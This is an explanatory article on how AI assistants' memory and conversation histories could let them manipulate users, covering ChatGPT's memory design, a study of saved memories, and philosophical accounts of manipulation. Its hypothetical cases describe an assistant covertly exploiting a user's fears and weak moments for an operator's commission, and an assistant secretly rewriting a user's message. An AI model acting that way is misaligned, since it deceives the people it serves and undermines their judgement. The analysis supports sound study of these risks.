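# How memory and long conversation histories could let AI assistants manipulate their users

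## What assistants remember and how remembering could become leverage

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that people use for advice, tasks and conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The first versions kept nothing from earlier conversations. Their makers have since added memory, which is information about a user that the system keeps after a conversation ends and gives the model in later ones. Memory saves people from explaining their job, diet or family in each new chat. It also leaves a company with a record of what people want and fear. Such a record can give leverage, the added power to change what someone believes or does that comes from knowing things about them.

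This worry predates chatbots. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) observed, with online advertising in mind, that someone who knows a person's habits, health and finances can learn where that person is weak, when they are most susceptible and how to frame a pitch. Advertisers mostly have to infer such things from clicks and purchases, whereas users tell an assistant directly. Whether that knowledge could become leverage depends partly on how much of it reaches the model and in what form.

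### Three ways the past reaches a reply

A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and an ordinary chat doesn't change them. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory research, lists these static parameters among the reasons models need added memory. Beyond its training, the model can draw only on its context, which is all the text the software supplies when requesting a reply, including the operator's instructions, the current chat and anything inserted from memory. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory.

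Each request to the model is independent of the one before, so the continuity a user feels in a chat comes from a transcript that the software keeps sending back. OpenAI's *Conversation state* illustrates this with a knock-knock joke, in which a program that wants the right response to "Orange" has to send the earlier "knock knock" and "Who's there?" along with it.

Within a single chat, the transcript serves as the assistant's memory. A remark from the first minute can still shape a reply three hours later, because the software includes it each time the model replies. Anthropic's larger models have a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several novels. As a chat nears the limit, the software can summarise the older turns and drop the originals, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. The transcript doesn't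 carry over when the user starts a new conversation, and *CALMem* (2026), a design for adding memory to chat software, points out that even a window of two million tokens holds nothing from yesterday's session.

A memory profile, a short written summary of the user drawn from past conversations, gets past that barrier because the software places it in the context of new ones. The system in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) starts with a form of empty categories, which a language model fills in and revises as the person talks. Users do not write the profile and may never read it. Commercial products differ in what they include. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory that leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, while OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that sensitive information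 can appear if the user has shared it. A profile also loses detail, so it may record "worried about losing her job" without the conversation behind those words.

Retrieval software searches the old conversations themselves for passages that bear on the present question and copies the best matches into the context. It commonly gives each stored passage an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can match a question about training courses to an old chat about redundancy even if the two share no words. In the 2025 design, each memory also has tags, a timestamp and links to five related memories. Google has extended retrieval beyond chat. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that one person's emails and photos can exceed a million-token context window by orders of magnitude, so the system selects pieces of them to include.

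An assistant's record of a user can be large and still inaccurate. Venkatachary's list of known faults includes a model attributing a brother's taste in music to the user who bought him concert tickets, and a model suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. An assistant that relies on such errors has less leverage than the size of its record would suggest.

### Knowledge, aim, opportunity, feedback

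Persuasion here means offering people reasons they can evaluate. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually covertly and often by exploiting a weakness. Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as its defining feature, whereas *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), stresses the damage to a person's capacity to reason.

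For memory to serve manipulation in full, four conditions have to hold:

1. *Knowledge.* The system has information about this particular user, such as a fear, a habit or a debt.
2. *Aim.* It pursues a goal other than the user's own. If it does so without telling the user, the goal is a hidden aim.
3. *Opportunity.* The user faces a choice that bears on that goal, at a moment when the system can say something about it.
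4. *Feedback.* The system can tell how the same user responded to earlier attempts, and can adjust.

Cruder manipulation needs only an aim and an opportunity, as when a seller falsely tells a stranger that a course has one place left. Knowledge and feedback make it possible to fit the trick to a particular person. The four conditions are a working checklist, not an established test. The cases that follow are each checked for which conditions were present and how good the evidence for them is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a related set: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. That set helps to decide whether a system's behaviour counts as manipulation, while the checklist is for working out what memory contributes to it.

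Memory gives an assistant knowledge about its user, but how much that knowledge helps it influence them is less clear. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that understands someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could select the arguments and emotional appeals most likely to overcome that person's resistance. This is a forecast of what models could do, and the relevant experiments disagree. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects of personalisation in 2025. The results may differ partly because the two teams meant different things by personalisation.

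Stored memories don't give an assistant an aim. If a file records a woman's fear of redundancy, an assistant could use it to help her as readily as to sell her something. One source of aims is the operator, the company that runs the assistant and writes its standing instructions. Akbulut and colleagues set the aim this way in nine studies with 10,101 participants. In both of the conditions where people talked to the model, the researchers gave it a covert goal in its instructions. In one they also directed it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive. The model was able to change beliefs and behaviour without months of stored history, in conversations that could be as short as five exchanges.

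Training can also create an incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive to influence people when influencing them raises the reward it receives during training. A system rewarded for clicks or viewing time could have such an incentive even though nobody specified it. They add that the system may not act on an incentive, because it may have had too little data or training to find the behaviour that raises its reward. A company's commercial interest in its users is therefore only weak evidence on its own that its assistant manipulates them.

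The claim that memory brings no aim of its own needs qualifying, because an assistant can put its reading of a user's past choices ahead of her present one even when no advertiser or operator wants it to. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines assistants that build a stable picture of a user and use it to contest or redirect current requests. When the assistant substituted its own version of the requested text, people still finished the task, but what they sent followed their instruction less faithfully. When it resisted openly, fewer people finished, but what they sent stayed true to the instruction.

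Memory affects opportunity less, mainly by extending it over time. A recommender system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues note, but one that optimises over many steps could change a person gradually. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, likewise argues that the risk of manipulation is greatest in long relationships, where personalised influence can accumulate. Short encounters can also affect a user's trust and sense of control.

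Memory provides some of the feedback an assistant would need to learn which appeals work on users. Old transcripts contain both the appeals and the replies, so a system that can search them has a rough log of what worked on whom, even if nobody set out to build one. But something still has to compare the attempts and draw conclusions, and the log misses whatever happens outside the chat. Records from outside the chat may also mislead. Google's system can read email, but according to Venkatachary, it may take a purchase confirmation as proof that the user wanted a book she returned the next day.

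### One tailored message, or months of adjustment

Single-message tailoring fits one message to a person's known traits, without learning from their reaction. Adaptive influence adjusts over many turns or sessions, based on how the same person reacted before.

Suppose Joan, who works in a payroll office, tells her assistant in March that two branches are merging and that she is afraid of redundancy. In June, she asks it whether a paid course in data analysis is worth the money. If the assistant remembers her fear and its operator earns an undisclosed commission on each enrolment, her question gives the assistant an opportunity to use that fear to sell her the course.

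A one-off tailored message needs only one line from her memory profile. It could open with the merger, say that people with the certificate are the last to be let go, and end with a link. That may work because it plays on her fears. But the system doesn't take into account how she responded to earlier messages, so if she declines, her refusal won't inform its next attempt.

Suppose the system can also search her chats from the spring. In April, it quoted salary figures to her and she changed the subject. A week later, it mentioned that other payroll staff were using a certain budgeting app, and she installed it. Late on two Sundays in May, she wrote that she felt useless and then agreed to things she had turned down in the daytime. The system could use this history to choose its timing, framing and target.

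The system could also choose when to raise a subject. It could give Joan a bland answer on Tuesday and bring the course up again at eleven on Sunday night, with the same facts and wording. To do this, it would have to wait until she opened the app or be able to send her a notification. Susser and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case from advertising, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people with suspected depression only at the hours when depression is thought to be worst. They condemn this as manipulative, but do not object to showing the psychiatrist's contact details to visitors to a health website. They also cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or defeated. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

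Framing concerns the kind of appeal. For Joan, the system would drop the salary figures and mention her colleagues instead. Researchers worked on this well before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* calls it persuasion profiling. The system adapts to which influence strategies work on a person, whereas an ordinary recommender adapts to what the person likes. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, tested such profiles in a field trial of email reminders with 1,129 people. A profile of this kind contains nothing about courses, so if it shows that Joan follows her peers, it is just as useful to someone promoting a loan or a candidate.

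Target means the belief or decision the system tries to influence. Joan can check the quality of the course by reading reviews or asking a colleague who took it. Her suspicion that nobody else would ever hire her is harder to check, and if she becomes convinced of it, she will need little persuading to buy the course. A system could work on that suspicion for weeks, in chats about other things, before any course came up, and Joan would never see anything that looked like a sales pitch. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* calls the extreme form preference laundering, in which a system's objectives become the user's own wishes after prolonged interaction. The paper presents this as a risk to guard against and documents no instance of it.

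An assistant that earned no commission could use the same transcripts to do the reverse. It could avoid mentioning the course on Sunday night, bring it up on Monday morning with the refund terms, and suggest that Joan ask whether her employer would pay.

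## ChatGPT's memory and what it records about people

ChatGPT was the first of the large assistants to get a memory, and researchers have since examined what it stores about real users. OpenAI began testing the feature in February 2024 with a small share of free and paying users, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, and it kept each item as a short note, which OpenAI calls a saved memory. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. Users could read the notes, delete them or turn the feature off. By September 2024, OpenAI had extended memory to all free users.

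OpenAI admits in *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about a redesign of the feature, that the notes worked poorly. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that", and they went out of date. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, Khemani (2026) describes a note in his own account which recorded that he was going to Bengaluru. ChatGPT was still putting it into his conversations when he was in San Francisco.

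On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first, and free users got a lighter version on 3 June. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, now went through old chats and wrote up whatever might be useful later. Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember something, and no longer saw each item as ChatGPT saved it.

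OpenAI released a more capable version of dreaming in early June 2026. This version updates what it has written as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which let it offer them the full system. By autumn 2026, ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Khemani believes the June update retired the old list of notes, but OpenAI still lets some users switch back to it.

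### How a remark reaches a later reply

Suppose Joan, the payroll worker who fears redundancy, had told ChatGPT that her branches were merging. Her remark could reach a later conversation as a saved memory, as part of a profile or through a search of her old chats. The route through saved memories is the best documented:

1. *Noticing.* While replying, the model picks out her remark as worth keeping. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, reproduce OpenAI's help page from January 2026, which explains that ChatGPT may save details that could be useful later without the user asking.
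2. *Writing.* The model composes a note, perhaps "User is worried about losing her job", and sends it to a tool called "bio". The developer Simon Willison published the instruction that describes this tool to the model the day after OpenAI announced the feature (Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*).
3. *Storing.* The software keeps the note apart from the chat it came from. OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not delete the note.
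4. *Inserting.* The software adds the notes to the context of later conversations. OpenAI's January page confirms this too.

Only the bio tool came to light through an extracted prompt. Firmer evidence now comes from Dash and colleagues, who found the tool's entries in the data files OpenAI gives users who request their own records. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that outsiders have also tried to plant entries in assistants' memories.

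OpenAI documents that dreaming, a background process, combines information from many conversations, but it does not publish the format, length or schedule of the resulting profile. Those details are less certain because they come from people who got ChatGPT to print its own context. In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described his profile in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. Its sections covered how he liked to receive answers, topics from past conversations, facts about him, about 40 recent chats, and technical data such as his local hour and how many days he had been active that month. Khemani says his own profile has 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, and estimates that ChatGPT updates it every few days.

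This evidence is imperfect because a model asked to print its context can make things up. Rehberger's printout included three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He checked his findings on two accounts and still warned that some might be wrong. Willison got a similar printout, but his prompt named the headings he wanted, so his result does little to confirm that those headings exist. The details under them are more convincing because they closely matched his life. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an academic test of whether memory makes models bring up irrelevant facts or agree too readily, also cites extracted prompts as evidence of how commercial assistants insert memories.

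When Rehberger asked ChatGPT in 2025 about three specific conversations from about a year earlier, it could not find them. Khemani reports that in 2026 OpenAI added a tool for searching old chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every reply, only when past context is likely to improve the answer.

Users may not notice when ChatGPT's memory of them affects a reply. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in that chat. He noticed the sign because he hadn't asked for it. If the same information had changed the wording of some advice, the change would have been harder to notice.

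### What a user can see and remove

Before June 2026, users could read their saved memories but had no page showing the profile. OpenAI then added a memory summary page, where users can correct what is shown or tell ChatGPT which subjects to raise. Khemani points out that a language model writes this summary from a profile that is already a language model's summary of the chats. OpenAI confirms that the page leaves things out, including details it considers "unsuitable for the summary". ChatGPT may also list the sources it used to personalise a reply, but the list can be incomplete.

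To remove her fear of redundancy from ChatGPT's memory, Joan would have to delete the saved memory, the chat in which she mentioned it and any file or connected email that repeats it. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete her old chats, and ChatGPT could draw new memories from them if she turned it on again. Her simplest protection would be to discuss the merger in a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless she later saves it as a regular one. Even with memory off, OpenAI keeps the right to use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

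### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash and colleagues studied real ChatGPT histories donated by volunteers. The volunteers had obtained their histories under the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. To qualify, each volunteer needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most were men, about two thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe.

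The team searched the files for entries made by the bio tool and found 2,050 memories. These came from 65 of the 80 people whose histories the team analyzed. Reports of the study differ on whether the memories came from 65 people or 80, and the paper's abstract mentions only the 80.

ChatGPT created about 96% of the memories without a direct request, although OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. The researchers identified requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found 84 requests. The terms listed in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The search may therefore have missed some requests, though it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall result.

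The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what each memory contained, then checked samples by hand. Personal data appeared in 28% of the memories. This category covers anything that helps to identify someone, and names were the most common kind, though Columbia Journalism Review reported the figure as the share with *sensitive* personal data. The law's special categories, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, appeared in 7%. About a third of participants had health information in memory.

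In January 2026, OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were classed as sensitive. Even if all 84 memories that users requested were among them, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories without being asked. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o agreed with the human labellers on legal categories only 74% of the time. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page no longer included the assurance about sensitive details.

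The study also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. The researchers defined this broadly, counting any mention of a person's wants, plans, beliefs, feelings, knowledge or other mental states, so "prefers short answers" would count. Wants were by far the largest group, at 73% of the psychological memories, and included ordinary preferences and goals. Feelings appeared in 14% of the psychological memories, or roughly 7% of all memories.

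Some entries in ChatGPT's memory would be useful to a manipulator. One recorded that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family, and was looking for more companionship. Another noted a fear of failure "particularly related to making major career decisions". A third described someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and little access to doctors. Each entry combines a weakness with the kind of decision it could affect, so a seller could exploit it with little need for the original conversation.

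On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appear in the user's history, a result widely repeated as "84% of memories trace back to what users said." That history included earlier memories, so a mistake in an old memory could count as support for a new one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. Shared words are also a weak test of accuracy, because "I am not going to Turkey" and "I am going to Turkey" have almost the same words.

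The team's other test is a better guide. In it, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The memories were fairly accurate overall, so an assistant that used them to influence people would usually be using true information.

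The results cover only saved memories, not the profiles that dreaming builds, which may contain more mistakes. Khemani's profile listed trips to Thailand and Turkey in overlapping periods of 2025. He had used ChatGPT to choose between the two countries, then went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey.

Dash and colleagues also tested a way to keep personal facts out of memory. They trained smaller models to rephrase a question before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" Human checkers reviewed about 36 questions and found that the reworded version nearly always revealed less about the user, and that the answers stayed about as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. This suggests people often tell an assistant more than it needs to help them. It would be harder to remove the personal details from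 a question like Joan's, where the right answer depends on her job and savings.

### Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory initially worked differently from ChatGPT's. When Anthropic introduced it in August 2025, Claude started each conversation with no information about the user and could search old chats by topic or date when needed. That September, Anthropic added a user profile, starting with Team plans. Khemani reports that the profile is about 1,000 tokens long, a quarter the length of ChatGPT's, and updates every 24 hours. Claude users can read the profile itself in their settings and request changes, while ChatGPT users see a summary of theirs.

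Gemini also keeps a profile, and Khemani found that each item in it shows when the system created and last updated it. Google's Personal Intelligence can also read a user's email, so it may detect decisions that the user never mentions to an assistant. Khemani's flight and hotel bookings for Thailand, for example, were in his email, but ChatGPT did not use them to correct his profile even after he connected the account.

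### Which of the four conditions ChatGPT's memory meets

ChatGPT's memory clearly gives it *knowledge* of its users. The donated files show that it recorded fears, health problems and money worries, mostly without being asked to. OpenAI describes the feature as a way for ChatGPT to know its users better.

Advertising gives OpenAI an *aim* of its own. On 9 February 2026, it began testing ads in the United States for adults on its free plan and low-cost Go plan, and it has since expanded to other countries. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads during the test to the current conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. If Joan asked about data analysis courses, an ad for one could appear below the answer, and ChatGPT's saved memories about her could help to select it. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health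 or politics, but it does not name fear of redundancy among the excluded topics.

This lacks the hidden aim that manipulation typically involves. OpenAI labels the ads and lets users turn off personalisation and see why an ad appeared. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* also states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers and that, by default, the model cannot see the ads. If that is accurate, OpenAI uses the memories for a commercial aim that does not shape ChatGPT's replies. The evidence for this separation is OpenAI's own description.

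Users create the *opportunity* for manipulation by bringing their decisions to ChatGPT. OpenAI explains why ads belong in ChatGPT by noting that people often use it when they are "working toward a decision".

There is little evidence of *feedback*. No published profile or donated memory shows ChatGPT recording which attempts to influence a user worked. The closest example is a line in Willison's printout that classed 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad. Those counts might help a company measure satisfaction, but the line does not connect them to any attempt by ChatGPT to persuade him. His profile also recorded that he often cross-checks information and asks for alternative sources. A persuader could use that habit to choose an approach, but the entry does not show how he responded to a particular appeal.

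The 2025 profile was also badly suited to learning from past attempts at persuasion. Rehberger found that its section on recent chats contained the user's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. If the assistant had tried to talk Joan into a course, that section would have shown her refusal but not the pitch. ChatGPT can now search the full transcripts, which include its replies. These printouts come from a handful of accounts, and most predate the 2026 redesign, so they don't rule out a better record today.

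OpenAI documents one record of how individual users respond to commercial appeals, which is kept by its advertising system. If personalisation is on, the ads a person hides or engages with can affect which ads they see next. OpenAI says these reactions do not enter ChatGPT's memory. If Joan clicked on an ad for a course, the ad system could use that click when choosing later ads, but the assistant would have that information only if she mentioned it in a chat.

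## Where helpful use of remembered facts becomes manipulation

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told his chatbot that he and his wife had separated, so that it would leave her out of the plans for a trip. Later, when he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a frustrating day at work, it brought up the divorce again. He told it that he hadn't asked for its views on his divorce at every chance, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it". His story appears in Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from May 2026. The account is his own recollection, and the article does not name the chatbot.

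Del Rosario's case looks like clumsy personalisation rather than manipulation. The chatbot had information about him, and his requests gave it openings to use it. But nothing in his account suggests an aim other than helping him, since nobody gained when he thought about his marriage. The chatbot also didn't adjust to feedback, as his plain objection changed nothing.

It matters whether the assistant was clumsy or manipulative, because the two problems need different fixes. Engineers can reduce clumsiness by making a system better at judging when a fact is welcome, and Google now lets users stop particular facts from resurfacing. But better judgment about when to mention a fact would also make manipulation harder to notice. A system built to use Del Rosario's divorce to sell him something would work best if it mentioned the divorce rarely, at moments when it would sway him. A drop in complaints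 would therefore not show that an assistant had stopped exploiting what it knew about its users.

Clumsy use of memory can still do harm. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues in the same article that chatbots build a story about a person from stored facts and present it to them as fact, which can "box you in". Yet Del Rosario likes it when the chatbot remembers that his children need car seats, or reminds him that he has a lot to do. That last reminder closely resembles the remark about his schedule that annoyed him, so a list of facts the chatbot may not use would not separate helpful uses from harmful ones.

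### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, groups most proposed definitions by whether they describe manipulation as trickery, pressure or a way of bypassing reason. In Noggle's running example, Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and giving her reasons has failed. Irving might nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, or find the part of it that she fears and heighten that fear. The last tactic requires him to know what Tonya fears, and an AI assistant's memory profile can contain that kind of information.

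The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is the most intuitive of these, but it is hard to define. A strict version covers only influences that skip deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of Irving's tactics would count, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. A loose version covers every influence that isn't a reason, so dressing up for a job interview and putting graphic warnings on cigarettes would both be manipulation. Some philosophers let appeals to emotion count as reasons, but they still have to explain which appeals are fair and which are manipulative.

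Massimo Renzo's account avoids some of this trouble. He argues that a manipulator turns a person's own reasoning against her, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. This would describe the case of Joan, the payroll worker, if an assistant used her fear of redundancy to sell her a course, because she would reason her way to the purchase. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, accounts of this kind have to specify which reasons matter, and Joan's view of her interests may differ from what is good for her.

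Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is trickery in a broad sense, in which the manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of three standards. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The standard for attention is the most useful for judging how an assistant uses memory, because it explains how a true fact can mislead. Dash and colleagues found most of ChatGPT's saved memories well supported, so an assistant that exploited them would seldom need to lie. It could mention a real fear so often that the user gave it too much weight.

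However, charm, nagging and emotional blackmail often involve no trick. Someone who gives in to the tenth request may know exactly what is happening. Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about how to judge whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Suppose an assistant talks a user out of a holiday by citing a debt that he has since paid. Philosophers who judge by what the assistant believed would call this an honest mistake, but those who judge by the facts might find it harder to excuse.

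Some manipulation works by pressure rather than trickery. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor neither persuades nor forces him. But pressure can't be the whole definition of manipulation, because skilful misdirection puts no pressure on anyone. Joel Rudinow had already argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness they believe will stop the target from resisting. Most people can ignore a chatbot that acts hurt, but an operator could learn from its record of past conversations that a particular user can't bear to disappoint anyone, and that the act might therefore work on them.

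A definition could count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, but it would not explain what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, including a lack of transparency, the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities and effects that the target doesn't want. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and no single one is essential.

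### Influence that the target cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that hiddenness is central to manipulation. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends openly tempt him with fine martinis until he has one. Other friends, who know that he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues conclude that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated him, even though he did what he himself thought best. He could see the temptation and weigh it, but he didn't know that anyone had planned his reading.

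An influence can be hidden in this sense even when the message is visible. Susser and colleagues cite reporting that Uber's app might tell a driver who was about to log off that he was $10 away from making $330. The driver could read the message but might not realise that the target was arbitrary, or that the message exploited people's preoccupation with goals. An assistant's reply can work the same way if the user sees the advice but not the memory that shaped it.

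Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this account because the target usually notices them. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Much hidden influence is also harmless. If an assistant remembers that a user lives in Leeds and gives him a recipe in grams without mentioning it, it has influenced him without his noticing but has done him no harm. Susser and colleagues' definition in their other 2019 paper excludes the recipe, because it also requires the influence to target and exploit a vulnerability.

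Noggle argues that manipulation isn't excused just because some hidden influence is unavoidable, as the maker of an assistant might argue. Every answer does have to put something first. A surgeon, for instance, has to begin with either the survival rate or the death rate. But in Noggle's example, passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, and this doesn't excuse a man on his way to a job interview who uses the crush to push a rival candidate out just as the doors close.

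Assistants also raise the question of intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative in a salesperson, though it has no intentions like a person's. Some philosophers would say that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who does not care whether his method gives the target any reason to do what he wants. A related view holds the designer responsible for taking too little care, so nobody has to decide whether software has a mind. Del Rosario's chatbot would probably still not count as manipulative, because nobody seems to have been using the divorce to get him to do anything.

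### Four tests for a remembered fact

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any use of a remembered fact:

1. *Whose aim does it serve?* Manipulators typically steer people towards ends of their own.
2. *Would the user object on learning how the assistant used the fact?* The martini drinker would feel manipulated if he found out why his friends had posted the articles.
3. *Does the fact bear on the question?* If it doesn't, it draws attention away from what matters.
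4. *Did the assistant choose the moment because the user's judgement was weak?* This applies Rudinow's point about weakness to timing.

Asking whether the user would object is an imperfect test for manipulation, because people also object to trivial things. Mike Taylor, a British consultant living in New Jersey, told a chatbot where he was from, and it later recommended a bar for a "proper pint". This irritated him because he had moved to America for the American bars, but his irritation doesn't make the tip manipulative. A more serious problem is that people may not object when they are being manipulated. If an assistant has convinced Joan that nobody else would hire her, she may be grateful when it uses her fear to sell her a course. It is safer to ask whether she would have objected before the influence began.

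The tests also need different kinds of evidence. A reader can often judge relevance from a single conversation. An investigator may need the operator's instructions and commercial agreements to find out whose aim a reply served. A pattern of timing shows up only in records that cover weeks. Users can't object to something they don't know about, and OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's list of the sources behind a personalised reply may be incomplete.

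### The same fact used well and badly

Suppose a man recovering from a gambling problem has told his assistant that he limits himself to $20 a month and tends to bet after bad days at work. One Friday he complains about his manager and then asks about the odds on a match. The assistant could remind him of his limit, or it could offer him a wager with a bookmaker that pays the assistant's operator. The reminder serves a goal he set for himself and is relevant to what he is about to do. The offer serves the bookmaker. His bad day is no reason to think the bet is a good one, and he would be angry to learn that it had prompted the offer.

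The assistant might also choose that Friday for the reminder because his judgement is weak then, so the timing test needs refining. He would still accept the reminder on a calm Sunday, but he would probably turn down the bet, which depends on his weak judgement. A better test is whether the influence would still work on the same person when he was thinking clearly.

In a hypothetical case in the Hindustan Times article, disclosure separates helpful use of a remembered fact from manipulation. A user mentions in passing that he is stressed about money. Weeks later he asks for career advice, and the chatbot steers him towards higher-paying jobs and away from ones that might suit him better, without telling him why. It could instead have made the same recommendations but explained that it had put pay first because of his earlier remark, and asked whether money was still a worry. In both versions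 the chatbot tries to serve him, uses a relevant fact and doesn't take advantage of a weak moment. But if he had received a raise since the remark, the explanation would give him a chance to correct the chatbot. Without it, he might follow the outdated advice.

The silent version is closer to a hidden mistake than to manipulation, because nobody is exploiting his anxiety. If a recruitment agency secretly paid the operator for each placement in a high-paying job, the same list would meet Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. In the same article, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, says that memory definitely steers results but that "we don't really know how much", and he keeps it turned off on his own accounts.

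The relevance of a remembered fact can matter even when nothing is hidden. Imagine a woman who has told her assistant that her father died of a heart attack at 52. She asks whether a cholesterol test is worth paying for, and the assistant mentions her father, because family history affects the answer. A month later she asks it to choose between two cruises. It recommends the expensive one and adds that her father never lived to enjoy his retirement. Suppose the operator earns a commission on both the test and the cruise, and tells her so each time. She can see the commission, the memory and the appeal, so an account based on hidden influence gives little reason to object. Noggle's standard for attention better explains what is wrong with the cruise advice, because her grief takes up attention that should go to the price and the itinerary. If she had said that her father's death made her want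 to travel while she could, she would have made it relevant to the choice.

### When the tests disagree

The tests can conflict when an assistant manipulates someone for her own good. In one of Noggle's variations, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Suppose Tonya has instead told an assistant about the abuse and her decision. At one in the morning, she asks it to help her write to her partner that she wants to come home. Without telling her, it makes the message cold and includes a detail from an old chat to remind her of the worst night.

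This serves the decision she made when she was thinking clearly, and the history of abuse is clearly relevant to what she is about to do. It also passes the timing test, since the same reminder would affect her in the daytime. But she might well object to the secrecy, perhaps furiously that night and less so a month later. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, as they do with the articles about calories. Renzo would agree that something is wrong, because the manipulator makes her happiness his goal but doesn't treat her as free to decide how to pursue it. Sarah Buss, however, argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and so doesn't take away their autonomy.

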